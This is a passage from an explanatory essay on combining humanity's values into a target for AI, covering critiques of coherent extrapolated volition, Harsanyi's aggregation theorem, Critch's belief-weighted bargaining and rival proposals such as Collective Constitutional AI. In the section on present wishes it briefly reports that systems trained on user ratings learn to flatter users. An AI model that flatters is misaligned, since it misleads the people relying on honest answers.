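One problem with continuing interaction is that an AI that learns from people while helping to run their lives also changes them, and then learns from the people it has changed. Britain's government similarly changed the balance of wishes within families it might have wanted to consult when it paid child benefit to mothers. Somebody would also have to choose the weights in Hibbard's formula. On the whole, though, an AI that keeps asking gives real people more chances to object than one that relies mainly on a forecast.

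Hibbard also thought people's volitions would probably not converge, in which case CEV would have no real influence on the future. Yudkowsky would consider a safe shutdown better than a confident mistake. But Hibbard pointed out that a shutdown would not prevent anyone else from building a different AI.

### Helping a group and harming its members

Some critics object to CEV because they accept that it is a reasonable way to help a group. They argue that a group is a different kind of thing from a person, and that what serves the group may be terrible for somebody in it. For example, representatives of everyone's volitions might bargain over the future, with some of them caring intensely about punishing heretics. The rest might be mildly against punishment but concede it in return for support on things they care about more. The resulting bargain could suit nearly everyone and still be worse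 than death for the heretics.

These critics suggest giving each person, from the start, a meaningful influence over whether the AI adopts preferences about that person. Heretics would then have a special say over plans to punish them. The suggestion would need limits, because it could let a violent man block his neighbours' preference that he stop. But it deals with the case in which people have the most to fear from a collective will. Weighing preferences by strength does not, because enough people's milder enthusiasm can outweigh one victim's horror, however strong.

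A defender can reply that the 2004 text is only a sketch, and that nobody should build an AI that pursues any fixed formula without continuing to improve it. The Last Judge might also reject such an outcome. But safeguards can fail, and these could be added to almost any goal, so they are not a reason to choose this one.

### Humanity as one mind

*Humanity as an entity* (Novikov, 2022) proposes a single self-aware superintelligence that would contain all of humanity's conflicting desires and work out for itself what it wants. The defenders of "collective volition" denied that they meant this. When the superintelligence found a contradiction, it would consult its model of human values on how to resolve it, though it might leave some contradictions unresolved. If two people were competing, for example, part of it could support one and part the other.

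Novikov admits the process is not well defined. It needs some initial rule for settling conflicts, and its conclusions would depend on the design of the mind that started it. One commenter doubted that a model could judge itself better than it judges anything else. Novikov answered that a fixed rule for combining people's values would leave the AI stuck with its designers' first guess. Yudkowsky gives the same reason for letting CEV rewrite itself, so the two proposals are more similar than Novikov suggests.

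Such an entity would certainly be an agent, but that would not make it humanity, just as a novelist who can imagine a whole village arguing is not the village. Two designers who started with different minds might produce entities that wanted different things, and each could claim to contain everyone.

### Whether values converge at all

The most sustained recent criticism comes from Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), a group based mainly at Google DeepMind. In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, they treat CEV as the clearest example of a search for a hidden goal that all humanity shares. They think CEV reduces moral disagreement to misunderstanding, lack of time or bad impulses. In their view, societies hold together despite real disagreement because they have courts, legislatures and customs for handling conflict.

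In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025), Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues reject what they call the "Axiom of Rational Convergence", the assumption that rational people with enough time and information would end up with the same beliefs and values. They compare it to Euclid's parallel postulate, which mathematicians can replace to get a different but consistent geometry. They also argue that some disagreements persist even when people have more education and time to think, such as whether there is a soul, as Christians believe and Buddhists deny, and whether fairness means equal shares or shares that depend on need or effort.

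Commenting on the LessWrong version of *Societal and technological progress*, one reader replied that CEV means acting where people's values already cohere, and does not impose agreement on them. The 2004 essay supports this reading. Yudkowsky thought it "quite unlikely" that there was one grand theory of morality for everyone to find, and he allowed that humankind might want nothing coherent. His proposal needs only enough agreement for the AI to do something useful, which is much less than full convergence.

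Leibo and colleagues (2024) also misdescribe the al-Qaeda example. They say the fundamentalists and the atheist discover that they agree on one volition of humankind. In Yudkowsky's story they agree only on advice about method, which is to include everyone, and the fundamentalists still expect everyone to accept Islam eventually. Nationalists and unionists voted for the Good Friday Agreement with similarly incompatible hopes.

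One of the paper's authors had a better answer to the LessWrong reader: whoever builds the system must decide how to measure agreement, and will do so by the standards of a particular culture. The result may look like imposed agreement to someone from another culture. In Yudkowsky's own example, Fred believes that people can become "celestial beings of pure energy", and the forecast assumes that a better-informed Fred would see this as a myth. Most readers will agree, but a programmer would have to make the same kind of judgement about religions with billions of followers, and the phrase "if we knew more" doesn't specify what counts as knowledge.

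The evidence that disagreements persist is weaker than it seems because it comes from real people, while CEV imagines people with far more knowledge and time. Leibo and colleagues also accept that better information can resolve some disputes. They propose instead that communities shape the AI systems they use and that authority be divided among many bodies. Another LessWrong reader worried that this would mean compromising with communities that treat atrocities as part of their culture. The 2025 paper does allow for widely held condemnations of extreme acts, such as war crimes. But somebody still has to decide which acts qualify, and that requires combining people's values on a smaller scale.

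Two of these researchers, Leibo and Vezhnevets, have since joined Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) in describing cooperation as "equilibrium selection". Driving works, for example, whether everyone keeps left or everyone keeps right. Trivedi and colleagues want AI, people and institutions to reach such arrangements together, which would require them to adapt to one another. An AI that knew only that drivers wanted to avoid crashes could not work out which side of the road they would choose.

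### Yudkowsky's later position

Yudkowsky warned in 2004 that he might abandon CEV within a year, but he still mentions it. He and Nate Soares cite it in *Aligned to whom?*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, as an example of a proposal that tries to be fair to everyone and gives nobody a reason to race to build the first superintelligence. They add that people could argue endlessly about its principles and details, and that those arguments would be important in a world where humanity had worked out how to aim a superintelligence precisely.

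That is much the same order of priorities as in 2004, when Yudkowsky thought that arguing about what humankind's volition would be was too much fun to be useful. He asked members of the SL4 list to donate $10 to his institute for every 48 hours they spent on it.

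## What a method for combining values must specify

An AI could act on humankind's wishes even if humankind is not an agent, but its designers would still need a rule for turning billions of wishes into one standard for action. Such a rule, together with its inputs, is an aggregation target. Someone who has given up on finding a collective human will might settle for an aggregation target instead, reasoning that it only has to be well defined.

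### Whether a rule needs somebody behind it

Governments already use rules of this kind. A consumer price index combines the purchases of millions of households into one basket of goods, and many countries raise pensions in line with the cost of that basket. No household buys exactly those goods, and people can use the index without believing that the nation is a single shopper. The index works because statisticians specify which households to survey, which prices to record and how to weight them, so two people with the same data will get the same figure.

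Research on AI uses a similar idea. In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) define an alignment target as a specification of the policy that an AI system should follow, where a policy assigns an outcome to each situation. The definition does not require the policy to be anyone's will. But an AI system must also be able to follow the policy, and they doubt that current systems can. They tested nine leading language models in three simulated jobs. In one, the model detects a leak at an industrial site and has instructions to wait for legal review. Rewording a scenario without changing anything morally important shifted how often a model took a given action by up to 99 percentage points.

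The main objection to the claim is that a rule nobody willed, however clear, may have no authority over people who would prefer another. Suppose a woman surveys her street, applies a published formula to the answers and repaints every front door in the winning colour. Her neighbours may agree that she did the sums correctly and still ask what gave her the right. A pensioner is in a better position, because a legislature she helped to elect chose the price index used for her pension, and a later one can change it.

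Defenders can reply that a result may get its authority from a fair procedure. Suppose two sisters both want their grandmother's clock and agree to toss a coin for it. They did not both want heads, but the loser has reason to let her sister have the clock because the toss gave each the same chance. The American philosopher John Rawls called this pure procedural justice. When there is no independent standard for the right result, a fair procedure makes its result fair.

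Rawls added that people must actually carry out the procedure. If the sister who has the clock announces that she would have won the toss, the other has no reason to let her keep it. This is a problem for a forecast of what humankind would decide, because nobody will have taken part in the imagined discussion. A real discussion among eight billion people is impossible, and a forecast of a fair one may be better than nothing in an emergency, but it is a much weaker reason for overruling somebody who objects than the result of a real discussion would be.

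People also disagree about which procedures are fair, and if they vote on that, they need a procedure for the vote. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, concludes that alignment has to be a continuing matter of governance. On this view, we should ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom and with what trade-offs, and the people it affects should be able to contest the answers. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, object that a legitimate process can still produce bad norms, since majorities have often endorsed discrimination. They are right, but this is compatible with LaCroix's view, because a fair procedure gives the losers a reason to comply without guaranteeing that they were wrong.

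There is also a practical reason to seek acceptance. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, considers two nations that might build a powerful AI together. If they cannot agree on how it should treat their interests, each may rush to build its own and lack the time to make it safe.

So an aggregation target can be well defined without being anybody's will, but it needs more than a definition before anyone is entitled to impose it. People can accept or contest a rule only if they know what it is, and that means settling at least six matters:

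1. who is in the base population, and on what date
2. which inputs count
3. which interactions between people are allowed
4. how the rule weights and combines the inputs
5. what happens when people don't agree
6. how the rule changes as people are born, die and regroup

### Who counts, and when

In 2010 the computer engineer Wei Dai described how someone could exploit a rule that gives every human equal weight. In his example, a villain who can copy his mind into a computer learns that an AI will extrapolate humanity's volition in a week. He makes a trillion copies of himself and gives each one a slightly different experience so that it will count as a separate person. The copies are nearly identical, so he can compress them to fit on his equipment. If the AI counts them all, everyone else on Earth has less than 1 per cent of the total weight.

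Counting only people who were alive before the copying began would exclude the copies, but any cutoff date favours some groups over others. In 1900 about a quarter of the world's people lived in Europe and about 8 per cent in Africa. Today about 9 per cent live in Europe and about 19 per cent in Africa. If the villain's trillion copies are an unfair gain, anyone who proposes counting everyone alive today needs to explain why more than a century of unequal population growth is not.

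A reasonable answer is that children grow up to disagree with their parents, while the copies have had no chance to. This suggests counting very similar minds as one. But then a million ordinary people who think alike would count as only a handful, while every eccentric would keep a full share. Weighting people by their hours of distinct experience would also stop copies from adding influence, but it would give an 80-year-old about four times the weight of a 20-year-old.

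The villain could get the same result without copying himself by killing everyone who disagrees with him. Counting only people who were alive on a date before anybody knew about the rule would remove the incentive for both crimes. It would also leave out everyone born since, so the people who choose the date have to decide how long they can wait between setting the list of people and using it.

Some people have suggested using a small base population, such as living Nobel laureates in the sciences, because their minds would be easier to study in detail. Laureates know more than most people, but the extrapolation is already supposed to add knowledge. The base population has to supply decent values, and Nobel Prizes in the sciences are not awarded for those.

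A rule must also specify which kinds of being count. Many defenders of a humans-only rule say that animals would still be protected because many people care about them. They add that humans can agree to cooperate on a shared AI or can obstruct it, whereas cows can do neither. This second argument explains whom the builders have to bargain with, but not who deserves a share. If shares depended on the power to obstruct, a general would deserve a larger share than a shepherd because he can obstruct the project far more effectively, and few of these defenders think that generals should count for more.

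### Wishes, judgements and volitions

A shopkeeper wants free parking outside her shop, but she judges that the town as a whole would be better off if it charged for parking. If she had seen the traffic studies, she might want the street closed to cars. A rule for combining values could take any of these three as her contribution. If it takes judgements, the group's resulting judgements may be inconsistent, as they were for the three judges in the injury case.

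The AI researcher Ben Goertzel prefers to use people's present goals and beliefs rather than extrapolated ones. His *Coherent Aggregated Volition* (2010) rewrites the story in which Fred plans to kill Steve and an AI finds that a wiser Fred would not want to. In Goertzel's version, Fred plans to marry Susie. The AI discovers that she reminds him of his mother, predicts that a more self-aware Fred would recoil from marrying her, and concludes that his volition does not include the marriage. The reasoning is the same in both stories, but most readers welcome it when it saves Steve's life and resent it when it stops Fred's wedding. A rule that uses extrapolated volitions therefore needs limits on where the extrapolation applies.

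Present wishes are difficult too, because people want different things when they reflect than when they react. Kazeev and Phan point out that users say they want accurate and honest AI but tend to give higher ratings to answers that agree with them. A system trained on those ratings learns to flatter. The same gap appears outside computing. In a 2019 survey by Transparency International, 54 per cent of people in Lebanon said they had used personal connections to get public services. Kazeev and Phan see this as a sensible response to bad institutions, but fear that an AI trained to accommodate it would help keep those institutions bad.

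The Lebanese figures measure what people do, which may be far from what they would choose if everyone else stopped doing it. Someone can pay a bribe to see a doctor and, without contradiction, want bribery to end. A rule that counts only the payment therefore includes one of that person's preferences and leaves out the other.

### Which interactions to allow

Goertzel later renamed his proposal "coherent blended volition" because readers took "aggregated" to mean "averaged" (Goertzel and Pitt 2012, *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*). A blend combines the most important parts of each view into something new, and each party has to agree that it keeps enough of their own view. People would do the blending themselves, with software to help them communicate, whereas in Yudkowsky's proposal an AI works out the result.

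Goertzel and Pitt cite as a model a method that facilitators used in South Africa as apartheid was ending. People from opposing sides met and worked through possible futures for the country in detail, which gave them something concrete to discuss and helped them get to know one another a little. Goertzel and Pitt want the internet to support similarly long exchanges between people who would not normally meet. They admit that most of it instead helps people find others who already agree with them and keeps their messages short.

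Goertzel's earlier *Iterated Collective Volition Extrapolation* (2005) combines forecasts with real discussion. People would build a machine to extrapolate humanity's volition, then study its results together before acting on them. A second machine would extrapolate the volition of the people who had studied the first forecast, and they would study the second forecast too. If successive forecasts agree for several rounds, people can begin to trust them. The advantage over a single forecast is that living people take part at every stage.

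The test is weaker than it looks because a forecast can change the views it predicts. In the music experiment, false download counts made many songs really popular. Similarly, people who keep reading that humanity will come to favour some policy may come to favour it for that reason, and the forecasts would then agree because the first one had influenced people's views and the later forecasts. A better test would show different forecasts to separate groups and check whether they still reached the same view.

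### What Harsanyi proved about weights

Suppose the population, inputs and interactions are all settled. The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that, under certain assumptions, there is only one kind of formula for combining what people want. He considered choices between lotteries, meaning options whose outcomes have known probabilities, and assumed that:

- each person's preferences fit expected-utility theory, so there is a number U_i for every outcome and the person prefers the lottery with the higher average
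- the group's preferences fit the same theory, with a utility W
- if everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, the group is too
- everyone uses the same probabilities

It follows that, apart from an added constant that affects no decision,

W = Σ w_i·U_i

where w_i is person i's weight. If the group must also favour any lottery that somebody prefers and nobody opposes, all the weights can be positive.

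By the third assumption, W can depend only on how much utility each person gets. A fifty-fifty lottery between two outcomes gives each person the average of their utilities in those outcomes, and it must also give the group the average of the two values of W. W must therefore be a weighted sum of people's utilities, because no other formula always preserves averages. Arrow's theorem doesn't rule this out, because Arrow allowed only rankings, while Harsanyi also used the strength of preference that people reveal in choosing between lotteries.

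The theorem leaves the weights open. Suppose Maya and Tom own a plot of land together and have these utilities:

| | Maya | Tom | W with weights 0.5 and 0.5 | W with weights 0.8 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | 10 | 0 | 5 | 8 |
| Car park | 0 | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| Garden | 7 | 6 | 6.5 | 6.8 |

With equal weights they plant a garden, and with the other weights they build a playground. Both results satisfy every one of Harsanyi's assumptions.

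Even equal weights mean nothing until somebody puts Maya's and Tom's utilities on a common scale. If Tom's utilities ran from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 10, they would describe the same preferences, since every lottery he prefers would still have the higher average utility. But the car park would now win, with 50 against 33.5 for the garden. One convention sets each person's worst outcome at 0 and best at 1, which treats a man who would be slightly annoyed to lose as if he had as much at stake as a woman who would be ruined. The weight given to each partner in a couple's spending decisions raises the same question, but pay and divorce law help to answer it.

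Some economists reject the second assumption. Suppose two patients equally need the only available kidney. With equal weights and a common scale, W is the same whether a hospital gives it to the first patient, gives it to the second or tosses a coin. Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the toss is better, because it gives both patients a chance. A follower of Harsanyi can answer that each patient wants fair treatment, so the utilities should already include it. This answer keeps the formula, but it means a designer cannot work out the utilities from outcomes alone.

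Goertzel's version needs even more choices. *Coherent Aggregated Volition* describes a search for a set of goals and beliefs that is logically consistent, compact, well supported by evidence and, on average, similar to what people already hold. The type of average can change which set is chosen. Suppose one set scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 for similarity to the views of three equal groups, while another scores 0.6 for each group. The first has the higher ordinary average, 0.63 compared with 0.6. But if the designer averages the square roots and squares the result, which penalises a very poor match, the second has the higher score, 0.6 compared with 0.54.

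Goertzel counts this freedom as an advantage. He expects people to argue for different settings, and suspects that CEV would have as many settings if somebody specified it in detail. He is probably right about CEV. But a group that knows how each setting affects it will argue for the one that suits it, so people would do better to agree on the settings before they see the results.

### When people expect different things

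Harsanyi's sum depends on everyone using the same probabilities. Critch studied two parties with different beliefs who build a machine to act for them both. They want its policy to be Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy would be better for one party without being worse for the other, as each judges by its own beliefs. Critch proved that the machine must then multiply each party's starting weight by the probability that party had given to what the machine has since observed.

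Suppose the parties start with equal weights, and one gives rain tomorrow a probability of 0.9 while the other gives it 0.1. If it rains, their weights become 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, a ratio of 9 to 1. If it stays dry, the ratio is 1 to 9. If the parties make the same forecasts for a second day and it rains on both days, the ratio reaches 81 to 1. The arithmetic is the same as in Bayes' rule for revising beliefs, but here it also changes how much each party's interests count.

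Critch's example shows why anyone would agree to this. Alice and Bob have a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each gets a utility of 30 from the whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will look red to the robot's camera, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will look green. If the robot cuts the cake in half, each gets a utility of 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it sees red and to Bob when it sees green, each expects a utility of 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both therefore prefer the second policy, which is in effect a bet on the colour.

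A robot with fixed weights cannot offer them this bet. If the weights are fairly even, it halves the cake whatever it sees, and if they are lopsided, it always gives the whole cake to the same person. Critch shows that under any fixed weights, at least one person expects to do worse than with the bet.

The result is sound, but the standard behind it is open to question. Alice and Bob both like the bet only because they hold contradictory beliefs, at most one of which can be right. The French philosopher Philippe Mongin called such agreement spurious unanimity. Two people betting on a cake can be left to bear the consequences of their beliefs, but it is harder to accept that a farmer's interests in medicine and schooling should count for a ninth as much as his neighbour's because he was wrong about the rain. If a rule for all of humanity worked this way, the interests of people with the least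 access to information would probably lose most of their weight.

Critch assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and have decided not to change their own. He notes that this is unrealistic when one party has seen evidence that the other has not, and that they might do better to exchange information first. If they come to hold the same beliefs, the weights stop shifting and Harsanyi's sum applies again. An extrapolation in which everyone "knew more" might have this effect, provided people who learned the same facts also came to expect the same things.

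Even then, someone would have to choose the starting weights. A policy that serves one party and ignores the other is also Pareto optimal, since any change would make the favoured party worse off. Critch leaves the choice to bargaining, in which each side compares the offer with what it could get alone. A country that could build its own AI would therefore have more bargaining power than one that could not. Anyone who wants equal weights for all people has to defend them on other grounds.

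### When there is no agreement

If a rule requires 95 per cent of people to agree before an AI acts, a minority of 6 per cent who think death gives life its meaning can stop it from curing ageing. If 90 per cent is enough, the other 10 per cent have reason to worry about what the rest might agree on. Yudkowsky proposed requiring more agreement for some kinds of action than for others, and having the AI do nothing if there was too little.

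A method for combining values should specify what an AI does by default when people disagree, because doing nothing also has consequences. If an AI controls a floodgate while two villages argue about it, one of them will flood whether the gate is open or shut. The villagers should know the gate's position before it rains. In the tests by Libert and colleagues, a model that always waits for a human scores as high on decisiveness as one that always acts, because people can plan around either.

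The AI should choose an option if everyone affected prefers it and every relevant authority permits it. Libert and colleagues take this to be the part of combining preferences that the impossibility theorems do not rule out. It covers few public questions, because on most of them someone prefers another option.

Another possibility is to divide up the world's resources. Goertzel supposes that, as people learn more, their minds tend towards one of several end points, and that the same person might reach different ones in different circumstances. Each end point could then get a share of resources in proportion to the chance that a random person would reach it. Goertzel acknowledged that people at every end point might dislike this arrangement. It could work for land or money, but not for the climate, which groups with different preferences would still have to share.

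### Births, deaths and new groups

A method must specify whether the population whose values it combines is fixed or updated over time. About 130 million people are born each year and about 60 million die. Ten years after the population was fixed, more than a billion people would be living under a rule that had never considered their wishes, and hundreds of millions of the people it had counted would be dead. If the rule were updated with every birth, each group would have a reason to grow, much the same reason as Dai's villain has. A recount at fixed intervals, like a census, would reduce both problems without removing either.

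A method for combining values would also need rules for what happens when people regroup, just as company law has rules for mergers. When Czechoslovakia split in 1993, the two new states had to divide its property and decide which treaties to keep. If Czechs and Slovaks had together chosen a target for a public AI system, they would also have had to decide whether each state inherited it, and whether people who had been outvoted in the old country could reopen the question in their new one.

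Somebody must also have the power to change the rule. As with CEV, the easier the rule is to change, the less secure a minority will be. Kazeev and Phan suggest publishing each version of an AI's basic standards with the reasons for it, and letting researchers, regulators and affected communities challenge them. This would make changes visible but would not settle who decides when a community and a regulator object for opposite reasons.

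### Rival targets compared

The best-known attempt to write rules for an AI from public opinion is Collective Constitutional AI. In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans what principles a chatbot should follow. Participants voted on short statements and could add their own, but they could not reply to one another. Software grouped participants with similar opinions, and the researchers kept statements that had support across the groups. They turned these into a "constitution" and trained a test model on it. In 2024 Anthropic added one principle from the exercise, on respect for people with disabilities, to the constitution for its commercial models.

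Later projects have asked a wider range of people. The Collective Intelligence Project has run regular surveys about AI in dozens of countries, and in 2025 OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world about its rules for how its models should behave. Both still left it to a company to decide what to do with the answers.

Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI should meet standards for its particular role, negotiated by the people with a stake in that role, rather than match the preferences of one person or of everyone combined. We judge an accountant by the standards of accountancy, which clients, tax authorities and lenders can all accept even though they want different things from the accounts. On this view, an AI that helps with tax returns needs standards for that job, which people can write without combining all of humanity's values.

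Another option is to let each public set its own target. Libert and colleagues describe recent work of this kind, including proposals for systems that users can steer towards a particular outlook and for deciding who has authority to choose in which situations. This approach avoids a single total for all humanity, but somebody still has to decide who belongs to each public, which was the question in Ireland. LaCroix points out that when police forces use software to predict crime, the people it affects most have the least ability to correct it. If the police are the public that sets the target, having many targets doesn't help those people.

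Kazeev and Phan want fixed minimum standards instead of aggregated preferences. An AI should be as competent as possible while staying accurate, honest and lawful, and no majority could vote to remove these limits. For example, it could help a salesman write a persuasive pitch but not invent a customer's testimonial. It would still adapt to local customs, and to disagreements where neither side is simply wrong, such as whether growth matters more than conservation.

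Where a proposal is not explicit about one of the six matters, the table gives the most natural reading.

| | Blended volition | Collective Constitutional AI | Role-specific norms | Several targets | Fixed floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who counts | People who join the discussion | About 1,000 Americans in 2023 | Those with a stake in the role | Members of each public | No count for the floor itself |
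| Inputs | Present values and outlooks | Votes on statements | Claims about how to do the job | Whatever each public chooses | Tests against facts and outcomes |
| Interactions | Long talks between opponents | Adding statements, no replies | Negotiation | Mostly within each public | Public challenges to the floor |
| Combination | A blend that each party recognises | Support across opinion groups | Terms that all sides accept | No overall total | Competence within fixed limits |
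| No agreement | More talking | Leave the statement out | Narrow the role or keep negotiating | Publics go separate ways | Set out reasonable views, or decline |
| Revision | As people's views develop | A new survey | Renegotiation | Each public decides | New published versions |

Of the five, blended volition and role-specific norms deal most directly with the objection about authority, because people have to accept the result themselves. But this also means that anyone can refuse to agree. A party to a blend can always say that too little of its view has survived, and Goertzel and Pitt offer no test for whether it is right. Role-specific norms are more likely to succeed, since people who disagree about religion can often agree about tax returns. Kazeev and Phan object that negotiators who accept bribery or discrimination may endorse it in the norms they negotiate. This is a reason to limit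 what people can negotiate, and most writers on the subject, including those who favour pluralism, accept a few limits.

Those who propose the floor have to explain where its limits come from. They accept that the floor belongs to a tradition, but argue that facts and outcomes can show whether an AI is accurate or competent, whereas there is no such test for, say, the proper role of women. The argument works well for accuracy but less well for lawfulness, by which they mean that an AI should not help people evade rules that apply predictably to everyone. A cruel law can be perfectly predictable, and whether an AI should help someone escape it is a question of values that measurement can't settle.

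If a government requires AI models to endorse a false claim and the law does not allow silence, no answer can be both lawful and honest. The developer then has to obey or leave the country, and its choice decides whether people there get a model that endorses the false claim or no model from that developer.
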